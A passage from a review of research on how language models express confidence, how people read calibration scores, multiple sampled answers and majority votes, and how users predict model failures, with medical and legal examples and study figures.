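|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 (85%) | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 55% | 10 | 7 (70%) | 0.15 | 0.015 |

The contributions add up to an expected calibration error of 0.09. Average confidence over all 100 answers is 85 percent and accuracy is 79 percent, a gap of only six points, because confidence that is too low in the bottom band partly offsets confidence that is too high in the others. Expected calibration error counts both kinds of mistake without letting them offset each other.

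They measured discrimination by comparing pairs of right and wrong answers, so guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

The calibration gap is how much worse readers' estimates are calibrated than the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is how much worse those estimates are than the model's confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the figures behind both gaps and the results for wording matched to the model's confidence.

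| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, readers | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error, readers with matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination, readers | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Discrimination, readers with matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

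With ordinary explanations, the calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM 2 and 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by overestimating the model. The discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models. Readers of GPT-4o mini were almost as well calibrated as the model but could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly did little better. Their discrimination on GPT-3.5's answers was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But these were laypeople rating themselves, so the result is weak evidence about real experts.

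In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations of three lengths: long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), and a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The model had chosen its answer before it wrote the explanation, so a longer explanation couldn't make the answer more accurate. Readers were still more confident in answers with longer explanations. Their discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, so the extra text didn't help them spot errors.

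### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The second experiment also varied how sure the model sounded. Different people read the same answer introduced with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and the surer the wording, the more confident they were.

To estimate the effect of matched wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the phrase fit the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they matched "not sure" to a confidence of 65 percent or less, "somewhat sure" to 65 to 75 percent, and "sure" to anything higher. The discrimination gap fell from 0.16 to 0.06 for GPT-3.5, and by about half for GPT-4o mini.

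No participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence throughout. The researchers also picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which overstates how well the method works. But even averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, calibration error for readers of GPT-3.5 was 0.203 and discrimination was 0.649, both better than with ordinary explanations.

The prompts may also have changed more than the tone, because they told the model to explain why it was not sure. In one physics example, GPT-3.5 then argued against its own correct answer and finally named another option. A further experiment largely avoided this problem by having the models reword existing explanations, and it produced similar improvements.

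Matched wording didn't make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but rarely had a better one. When participants overrode the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. An expert in the subject could make better use of the same warning.

### Where a confidence signal comes from

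Answer probabilities are available only if the provider reveals them. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) could not obtain them for GPT-5. The probabilities are also harder to interpret when the model answers in its own words, because they are split among different phrases for the same diagnosis. A model may give "heart attack" a low probability only because it was almost as likely to write "myocardial infarction". Asking the model whether its answer is true, as Steyvers and colleagues did, avoids this problem but requires a second request.

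Decision models such as Jev are an exception. They choose from a list of options and return a probability for each, instead of writing text. A doctor can use one only when somebody has already listed the options.

Users of any chat product can ask the model how sure it is. But the model generates its reply in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) found calibration errors of up to 44 percent in the confidence expressed by five commercial models. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model that states its confidence before its reasoning can't take that reasoning into account.

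Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound too sure. Developers train models on answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer detailed, persuasive ones. A model that has already written an answer may also produce whatever text best supports it.

Measuring agreement across repeated answers doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but the model has to answer each question several times, and software has to determine which answers count as the same. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes one method, which scores how similar five diagnoses are in meaning.

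Agreement between repeated answers fails as a signal when a model repeats its mistakes. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, ran 13 decision models three times on 1,273 exam questions. One model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, gave the same answer every time to all 1,271 questions it answered. It got 137 of them wrong, and agreement could not have flagged any of those errors. Jev changed its answer on only 24 questions but got 149 wrong on the first run.

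### What 90 percent means in a medical test

A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) reports a test of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, which had to predict from hospital records which of 300 patients had acute kidney injury. With a plain prompt, the model's stated confidence averaged 86 percent, but it was right 49 percent of the time. With worked examples and evidence from a second program, it stated 94 percent and was right 75 percent of the time. With the examples alone, its confidence separated right from wrong predictions hardly better than guessing (0.53, where guessing would score 0.5).

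They then estimated the model's reliability from outside, by measuring how far its reasons differed from those of the second program, which they had trained on thousands of similar patients. One version reduced the calibration error from 0.254 to 0.043, but its discrimination was only 0.55. Another had a calibration error of 0.080 and a discrimination of 0.71. A doctor would be better off with the second version, although the first looks better on calibration alone. Neither can be used for an ordinary open question, because there is no trained second program to compare the model with.

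Newer models are considerably better calibrated. In Tahermazandarani and colleagues' test of 500 medical exam questions, GPT-5 was right on 83 percent and its stated confidence averaged 81 percent, with a calibration error of 0.040. It gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 3.4 percent of the questions, compared with 18 percent for GPT-4o. On rheumatology questions, *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.074 for GPT-6 Sol.

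But a model that scores well on one test may not score well on another. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compared the probabilities that Jev returned with those that GPT-6 Sol stated when asked. The table shows the results for answers that either model gave a probability of at least 90 percent. The first row comes from Freyer and colleagues, who didn't test GPT-6 Sol's confidence.

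| Test | Jev: share of answers at 90% or more | Jev: right among these | GPT-6 Sol: share of answers at 90% or more | GPT-6 Sol: right among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard exam questions | 68.9% | 98.3% | – | – |
| Exam questions, some with no valid answer | 52.9% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 85.9% |
| Questions about research abstracts | 76.8% | 87.8% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Hard published cases | 17.3% | 75.9% | 71.1% | 91.1% |

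A doctor who had learned from exam questions that Jev was nearly always right when it gave a high probability would be badly misled on hard cases, where a quarter of such answers were wrong. GPT-6 Sol was more consistent, with 86 to 91 percent of its high-probability answers correct. That is still below the probabilities it usually stated, which averaged 97 percent on the second test.

The same stated probability can also be more accurate from one model than from another. Freyer and colleagues looked at the answers to which each decision model assigned a probability of at least 90 percent. The average probability for these answers was 98 percent for both Jev and a rival called Solar Decide, but 98 percent of Jev's were right, compared with only 89 percent of Solar Decide's.

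GPT-6 Sol's inflated figures still contained useful information. On the second test, about 94 percent of the answers in its more confident half were right, the same as for Jev. However, only 41 percent of the answers it gave a probability of 80 to 90 percent were right. A lawyer or doctor who saw "85% sure" would take it as mild doubt, but in this test such an answer was more likely wrong than right. Testing the model on local cases could reveal this gap, and a product could then show the observed share of right answers instead of the model's own number.

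Choosing a more accurate model may sometimes help more than having a good confidence signal. If a doctor accepted Jev's answers to the standard exam questions when its confidence was 90 percent or above and checked the rest, the doctor would check 396 answers, correct 134 errors and miss 15 among the accepted answers. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most accurate text-writing model in the same study, made 40 errors in total. Accepting all of its answers unchecked would therefore leave 25 more errors but save 396 checks.

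Jev's probabilities also varied between runs, by about 1.5 percentage points on average. This matters only when an answer falls near a cut-off. Freyer and colleagues give the example of an answer that gets 89 percent on one run and 91 percent on the next, so a clinician would review it the first time and accept it the second.

### Questions with no right answer

Doctors often have incomplete information, and a useful confidence signal should fall when something essential is missing. In the first of two tests of this, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings to the questions, the strongest of which said that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. The models' confidence barely changed. They consider this a failure, but confidence arguably should have stayed the same, because they hadn't removed anything from the cases and the models' accuracy barely changed either.

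The second test replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81 to 69 percent, but it now gave a wrong answer with high confidence on nearly 19 percent of questions.

These questions kept all the patient's details and removed only the correct answer, which isn't quite the problem a doctor faces. A model that recognised the disease but couldn't find it in the list might reasonably hesitate to say that information was lacking. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's second test had separate options for an unlisted answer and an unanswerable question. GPT-6 Sol chose "None of the above" on 74 percent of the questions where that was correct. It chose "I don't know or cannot answer" on under 9 percent of the 162 unanswerable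 questions, 100 of which concerned an organ that doesn't exist. By their figures, the unanswerable questions account for about 148 of its 237 errors on the test.

Neither model was told that some questions might be unanswerable. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite an earlier study in which GPT-4o recognised about 4 percent of such questions with an ordinary prompt, but 44 to 52 percent when the prompt included a warning about them. Adding a one-sentence warning could therefore help a hospital a good deal, although it might also lead the model to decline questions it could answer.

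A hospital could test the confidence score more directly by removing or changing details about the patient. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* sets out a test that reruns complete diagnostic work-ups, sometimes without the patient's history and sometimes with normal results in place of those that confirm the disease. If the score reflects the evidence, it should fall in both cases.

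### From a probability to a phrase

People can misunderstand even a well-calibrated probability when a model puts it into words. Ulmer and colleagues report studies in which people used "possible" for probabilities from 17 to 89 percent. People also took the word to mean a higher probability when it described a more serious condition. They thought deafness was more likely than insomnia when a speaker called both "possible", even though the two conditions were equally common.

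Numbers avoid some of this confusion. Listeners generally prefer them, and in medicine speakers tend to as well, especially when the consequences are serious. But "65 percent" sounds like a measurement even when it is a rough guess, and people who are uncomfortable with numbers may misread it.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how well nine models turn probabilities into phrases. They gave each model lists of 100 simulated risk estimates, presented as predictions about topics such as cancer, floods or restaurants. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

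Likelihood is how probable an event is, while uncertainty is how far off that estimate might be. A 30 percent risk of cancer calculated from 50 patients is more uncertain than the same figure calculated from 950.

The researchers scored whether a model used stronger phrases for higher values, and deducted points if it left many phrases unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its phrases closely matched the probabilities experts assign to them. For uncertainty it scored 0.37, and no other model scored above 0.40. GPT-5.4 also picked the same phrases every time it received the same list.

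The uncertainty scores probably make the models look worse than they are. Even in the least certain of the simulated predictions, the estimates typically varied by only about 7 percentage points, so a model had no good reason to say "completely uncertain". When the researchers scored uncertainty by how widely the estimates were spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. A patient who hears from a model that a treatment is "likely" to work may get a fair idea of the odds, but learns little from "somewhat certain" about how reliable those odds are.

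Whether a model expresses uncertainty in the first person can also matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but…" reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

### One score for the answer or one for each part

An answer about a drug may be right about what the drug treats but wrong about the dose, and a single confidence score can't show which part is uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed confidence displays make people check more carefully. Their 192 participants were Americans, nearly all with university degrees, and none worked in medicine. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared responses from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in a response or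 search the web before answering.

The researchers assigned 48 people to each of four displays:

- no information about uncertainty;
- a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole response, which the model had stated itself;
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score;
- the response with words shaded red according to how improbable they had been when the model wrote them.

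| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answer correct | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole response | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people's final answers significantly more accurate. Shaded words increased agreement with the model by about six percentage points, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This may be partly because a word's probability is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model can write a false sentence in entirely predictable words, and the lack of red shading may then reassure the reader.

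Participants who saw the diagram checked the model's answers less. They opened links on 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent for those who were shown no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25 percent, compared with 34 percent. They agreed with the model no more often than the other group and were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants treated the diagram itself as a kind of check. One participant wrote that there was no need to verify because the tool had summarised "all key information."

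The size of the drop in link use is doubtful. Elsewhere the paper gives the rate of link use with the diagram as 12 percent when the model was right and 20 percent when it was wrong, which can't average to 32 percent. The study also compared each display with the baseline on at least ten outcomes, so one or two significant differences could be due to chance, though it found more than that.

The results are also hard to attribute to the level of detail. The displays differed in how they looked and where their scores came from, and the diagram added arguments that the other groups may not have seen laid out this way. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this by saying that real products would differ in the same ways. The study is therefore a weak test of whether detail itself changes what people verify, though it compares the three products fairly.

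They also did not try to correct the model's scores, which were often too confident. Some participants noticed that the scores didn't always match the quality of the answers. Others couldn't tell how the model had arrived at them. One participant who saw the single score used it as a doctor might, writing that at around 50 percent, "I had to really dig to try and fact check the response." With better scores, that checking might have been useful more often.

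### Few tests with professionals

Few experiments have tested how clinicians or lawyers respond to a language model's displayed confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2025 study of AI confidence in breast cancer care, but note that research on displayed uncertainty is mainly about systems that sort cases into categories rather than models that write answers. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment saw sources but no confidence score.

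Professionals might well benefit more than the laypeople in these studies, because they can fall back on their own knowledge. Chanda and colleagues' physicians were usually right before they saw any advice, so if a warning had led them to reject a doubtful answer, their own would often have been better. But professionals may also be open to the same influences as laypeople. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of how surgeons use models' advice, warns that a well-written answer can make a difficult case seem settled even when the model has failed to recognise uncertainty.

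A low score could also lead professionals to reject good advice. Of the 396 exam answers that Jev scored below 90 percent, 262 were right. A physician who discarded all of these answers would lose about two right answers for every wrong one, whereas checking them would take only time.

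## Showing users several answers at once

A confidence score sums up a model's uncertainty in one number or phrase, which the reader has to take on trust. A product could instead ask the model the same question several times and show all the answers. A physician might then see four answers in favour of a transfusion and one against.

### Ten answers from GPT-4

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested this idea on 19 people at their university, nearly all graduate students. Each participant worked on one of four questions: who invented the light bulb, a logic puzzle about siblings, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn and why, or how an engineer can keep a healthy work-life balance. They answered it alone and then with GPT-4's help in three conditions:

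- one answer, with up to two minutes to read it;
- ten answers in plain text, with up to four minutes;
- another ten answers, with similar sentences highlighted in the same colour to make comparison easier.

The researchers set the temperature to 1 so that the answers would vary noticeably. They told participants to imagine they had asked the model the same question ten separate times. Half the participants saw the single answer first, and the other half saw both sets of ten first.

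After each condition, participants filled in questionnaires about their workload, how human-like the model seemed, and how much they trusted it, including how reliable and competent they thought it was. None of these measures differed significantly between conditions in statistical tests, not even workload, although ten answers take much longer to read than one. Swoopes and colleagues suspect that some participants didn't read the ten answers thoroughly.

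This result is weak evidence that the display makes no difference. A study of 19 people can reliably detect only large effects. The overall comparison also combined questions where the ten answers agreed with questions where they conflicted. If agreement raises trust and conflict lowers it, the effects would partly cancel out. Only five participants saw the logic puzzle, where the answers flatly contradicted one another.

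### How participants interpreted the answers

The interviews suggest that both effects occurred. Some participants cross-checked the answers and treated agreement as confirmation. One who had asked about Jupiter said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." A participant who had the logic puzzle was inclined to trust a single answer, but after seeing ten conflicting ones decided that the model had "no idea what it's talking about."

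Others took variation as a good sign. One participant thought the differing accounts of the light bulb showed that the model was "really knowledgeable", but admitted that some of the facts might be untrue. Another said they trusted several answers more than a single one because they could always find something they approved of. Choosing answers this way would be dangerous in a hospital. If a model recommends a transfusion in one run out of five, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of five answers will recommend it, so a physician who already favoured a transfusion would often find support.

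A short explanation of how models work might prevent some of these misreadings. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed some participants a roughly five-minute video that presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. In a follow-up study with 604 people, the video made participants less likely to rely on self-contradictory responses. The researchers didn't test whether it had the same effect when separate answers conflicted.

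The logic puzzle also shows why counting answers can fail. Keira has a brother, but she is the oldest child in her family. Clarissa and Olive are each the youngest in theirs, and Clarissa has a brother while Olive has a sister, so Clarissa is the one with an elder brother. Of the ten answers that the paper reproduces, eight begin by naming Keira and only two name Clarissa, so a user who followed the majority would have been wrong. Swoopes and colleagues ask what would happen if a model gave the wrong answer more often than the right one, as it did in this set.

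### Whether people decide better

A change in trust doesn't necessarily change what people do. When Kim and colleagues watched people use ChatGPT, some lost confidence after it changed its answer. But participants changed their own answers between the two parts of the session in only 3 of 47 cases.

*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment that measured both impressions and behaviour. The researchers asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then gave them one, two or three passages based on ChatGPT's answers. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany.

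Participants rated the AI as less capable when the passages conflicted. Conflict also improved their scores on a short comprehension test when the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many passages were correct, but only with two passages, not three. Lee and colleagues suggest that conflict made people read more carefully, but that three passages were tiring and encouraged them to follow the majority. One participant, for example, was confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages."

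The researchers also counted how often people who first gave a different answer switched to the one in all or most of the passages.

| Passages shown | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three, with one disagreeing | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement made people more likely to keep their own answer, but by about the same amount whether that answer was right or wrong, so it didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. The groups were small and everyone answered the same question, so these percentages are rough.

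Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than 90 percent of the time and two answers otherwise. The case for two depends on the comprehension scores, because users who see two conflicting passages have no majority answer to switch to. The 90 percent cut-off is also doubtful. When the researchers resampled their data to imitate models of different accuracy, the comprehension benefit of two passages kept growing up to 98 percent accuracy.

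*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) measured decisions more thoroughly. In its main study, 260 people each made 50 predictions of one of three kinds: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet their partner again. They first predicted alone, then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and made a final prediction. Each adviser was right 70 percent of the time.

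With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 percent on the dating task. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. The table shows what people did when they had three advisers and disagreed with most or all of them.

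| Task | Adopted right advice: all three agreed | Adopted right advice: one dissented | Kept own right answer: all three agreed | Kept own right answer: one dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

On the income task, people gave up their own correct answer 79 percent of the time when all three advisers were wrong. When one adviser dissented, this fell to 40 percent, but people also accepted correct advice about half as often. When five advisers split three to two, the advice didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task.

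These advisers were simple statistical models with explanations written by GPT-4o, and the researchers chose them partly because their predictions varied. Five runs of one language model would probably share more errors, so agreement among those runs would deserve less weight than agreement among these advisers.

There is less evidence about experts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 101 radiologists a list of GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses for each of 20 cases. The list came from one response, not five separate runs, but the radiologists still saw alternatives. Those who saw the list were not significantly more accurate than those with no AI help. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they adopted it 63 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 percent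 when GPT-4 gave a single wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages physicians from considering others. However, GPT-4's first choice was wrong on seven cases when it gave a list and on five when it gave a single diagnosis. Radiologists could have reached some of the same wrong diagnoses unaided, so some of the gap between the two formats may come from which cases GPT-4 got wrong.

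### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between answers is evidence of correctness if a model repeats its right answers more often than its wrong ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, points out that a majority vote can work even for a model that is right only 30 percent of the time. If three of ten answers are right and the other seven are all different, the right answer gets the most votes. But if those seven answers repeat the same mistake, that mistake gets the most votes. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), voting helps a great deal when errors are independent and not at all when they are perfectly correlated.

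Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 100 mg, but patients with weak kidneys should get 50 mg. For one of these patients, a model overlooks the kidney test in 95 percent of its runs and recommends 100 mg. If the physician sees answers from five independent runs, the chance that all five recommend the wrong dose is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. Their agreement would look like strong confirmation of a dose that is twice what the patient should get.

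Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions of three kinds. A physician can't tell from five matching answers which of these kinds a question is.

| How the model answers | Questions | Expected to get five matching answers | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on every run | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong on every run | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Right on half its runs | 20 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| Total | 100 | 81.25 | 70.6 |

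A single answer from this model is right 80 percent of the time. When five answers match, they are right 87 percent of the time. More runs would hardly help. Even a thousand matching answers would be right only 87.5 percent of the time, because the ten consistent errors would remain.

Disagreement is more useful here. It would flag about 19 questions, and checking those would catch nearly half of the errors that a user who asked once would make.

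Models often repeat the same wrong answer when asked a question several times. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two open models eight times per question, with and without written reasoning before the answer. On hard science questions with four options, two wrong answers to the same question matched 61 to 65 percent of the time without reasoning and 74 to 77 percent with it. Picking wrong options at random would have produced a match a third of the time. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across five sets of questions.

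Reasoning also reduced the average share of questions that the models got wrong in more than half their runs, from 37 to 14 percent. It made the models more accurate overall, but made agreement less useful for finding the remaining errors. Both models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may behave differently.

Majority voting can do slightly worse than asking a model once. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), Gemini scored 78.5 percent on questions about videos when asked once and 77.4 percent with a majority vote of three runs. On the questions it got wrong, Gemini often made the same mistake in at least two runs, such as counting one person twice because they appeared in two shots.

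As Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal disputes suggested, asking different models doesn't fully solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

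At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but on a test with four options per question, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right about as often. Seeing all the answers therefore helps only a lawyer who can already judge them.

### Reading time and summaries

GPT-4's step-by-step explanations for the radiologists averaged 189 words. Reading five of them would take about four minutes, compared with under one minute for a single explanation, so a physician who asked 20 questions a day would spend about an extra hour reading. Long legal memos would take far longer, and a reader in a hurry might just count the conclusions, as Lee and colleagues' participants did.

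Even researchers who routinely compare a model's answers find it hard to read several at once. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 of them, who often looked at five to ten answers but found the amount of text overwhelming. The team then built a diagram that merges shared wording into one path and branches where answers differ. In three online studies with 40 to 47 participants each, the diagram helped people judge which of two sets of answers was more varied. A plain list worked better for finding specific differences, as a doctor comparing two doses needs to do.

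Software could also direct readers to the points most worth checking. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a program that finds and ranks the uncertain parts of one long answer and suggests how to respond to each. With it, the 18 participants checked answers more efficiently under a limited budget, and with less effort, than they did with ordinary confidence cues. A similar program could rank the differences between five answers, but it would miss any error that all five shared.

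Users may rely too much on a summary written by another model. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a source document. A model's explanation of whether the document supported an answer made them faster, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate. People who saw passages retrieved from the document were also faster than those who read the whole text, and their accuracy was comparable. This suggests that a summary of disagreement should quote the conflicting sentences instead of describing them. Even a summary with quotes might make readers check less elsewhere, as the diagram of arguments did in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment.

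For a busy physician, a count of the recommendations with one quoted reason for each would probably work better than five full answers. For the patient with heart failure, the summary could show that four answers recommended a transfusion because his haemoglobin was below 7 and one advised waiting because extra fluid could overload his heart. The physician could read that in a few seconds and open the full answers if the choice still seemed close. The summary would have to include the minority's reason even when only one answer gave it. In Landon and colleagues' study, for example, a bare count would have hidden Grok 3's lone argument for bridging.

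## Learning from past answers where a model will fail

People who use a model regularly also judge it by how it did before. A physician who has seen a model diagnose ten difficult cases correctly will probably trust it on the eleventh. This physician has to predict an answer that doesn't exist yet, whereas the physicians in Xu and colleagues' study ranked finished analyses. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) made the first large measurement of how people form such predictions.

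The term "human generalization function" refers to how a model's answer to one question changes a person's expectations about its answer to another. A person starts with some belief about how likely a model is to answer question x correctly, and may revise it after seeing how the model answered a different question, x′. The function gives the revised belief.

In the researchers' online survey, respondents estimated how likely a model was to get a question right, saw its answer to another question, and could then change their estimate. The researchers never named the model. They took the questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, which include questions on subjects from law to chemistry, as well as puzzles chosen because they are hard for models. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after estimates.

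Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's beliefs, so the researchers used software to pick pairs that were more likely to. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change a belief. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT told them apart 81 percent of the time, so people's generalisations follow a pattern. BERT predicts that a wrong answer to a chemistry question lowers people's expectations for a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't change their expectations for one about arithmetic. Wrong answers also change beliefs more often than right ones.

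### From a hard question to an easier one

A person who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus, because students learn that first. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model for which this inference fails because it answers every question about arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly but gets single-variable calculus wrong. They also imagine a weaker model that can do only arithmetic.

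Suppose an engineering firm has 60 questions about arithmetic, 20 about single-variable calculus and 20 about multivariable calculus. It tries two language models, one weaker than the other, and correctly concludes that the weaker one can do only arithmetic. After seeing the stronger one solve a multivariable problem, the firm trusts that model with all 100 questions.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
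|---|---|---|
| Questions the firm gives it | 60 | 100 |
| Right answers | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 20 |

The stronger model can do everything the weaker one can, but it gives the firm 20 wrong answers, while the weaker one gives none. If a wrong answer harms the firm more than a right one helps it, the firm would do better with the weaker model.

Vafa and colleagues found real cases of this with Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023. It correctly worked out how much households would spend out of extra income. People who saw this became more confident that it could do a line of basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also tracked one player's position through a football match but failed on an almost identical question.

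### When mistakes are costly

The researchers then compared eight models' actual answers with BERT's estimates of what people would expect. Suppose a user gains 1 from a right answer and loses α from a wrong one. The user should rely on the model only if the probability b of a right answer satisfies b > α(1 − b), or equivalently b > α/(1 + α). If the loss from a wrong answer is 99 times the gain from a right one, b must be above 99 percent.

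The score for each question is b if the model was right and α(1 − b) if it was wrong. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest total it could have reached, so a perfect score is 1. The table shows three of the eight models.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

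Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50 and 90 percent thresholds but worst at 99 percent, where Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when the stakes are high, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because people overestimate what these models can do.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. At the 99 percent threshold, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392, and each is based on only 500 pairs of questions. Dividing by the highest possible total also means that making fewer mistakes does little to raise a model's score. Nearly all the weight at that threshold falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score mainly measures how much people would have doubted those answers. Whichever model had answered, people would have given its wrong answers, on average, a little over a 60 percent chance of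 being right. A sounder conclusion is that GPT-4's mistakes were no easier to foresee. GPT-4 still makes far fewer mistakes than Alpaca, so a hospital would be safer using GPT-4 than Alpaca on the same questions.

### Judging a model by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation for such misjudgements, which is that people assume AI finds the same tasks hard as they do. They call this human projection. In their model, the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for AI is

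λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for AI)

where λ runs from 0, for someone who judges the AI's difficulty correctly, to 1, for someone who considers only what people find hard.

Projection matters because of how people learn about ability. Suppose half of a class is strong and half is weak. Strong students solve 99 percent of easy problems and 60 percent of hard ones, while weak students solve 80 percent of easy problems and 20 percent of hard ones. A teacher who sees one student attempt one problem should conclude the following:

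| What the teacher sees | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 5% |
| Fails a hard problem | 33% |
| Solves an easy problem | 55% |
| Solves a hard problem | 75% |

Failing an easy problem is strong evidence that a student is weak in the subject, but it may reveal little about a model that fails easy and hard problems equally often.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. It solved 82 percent, compared with 67 percent for adults recruited online, and how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people found harder. Their predictions of its success fell by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong, and by about twice as much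 when they predicted another person's success.

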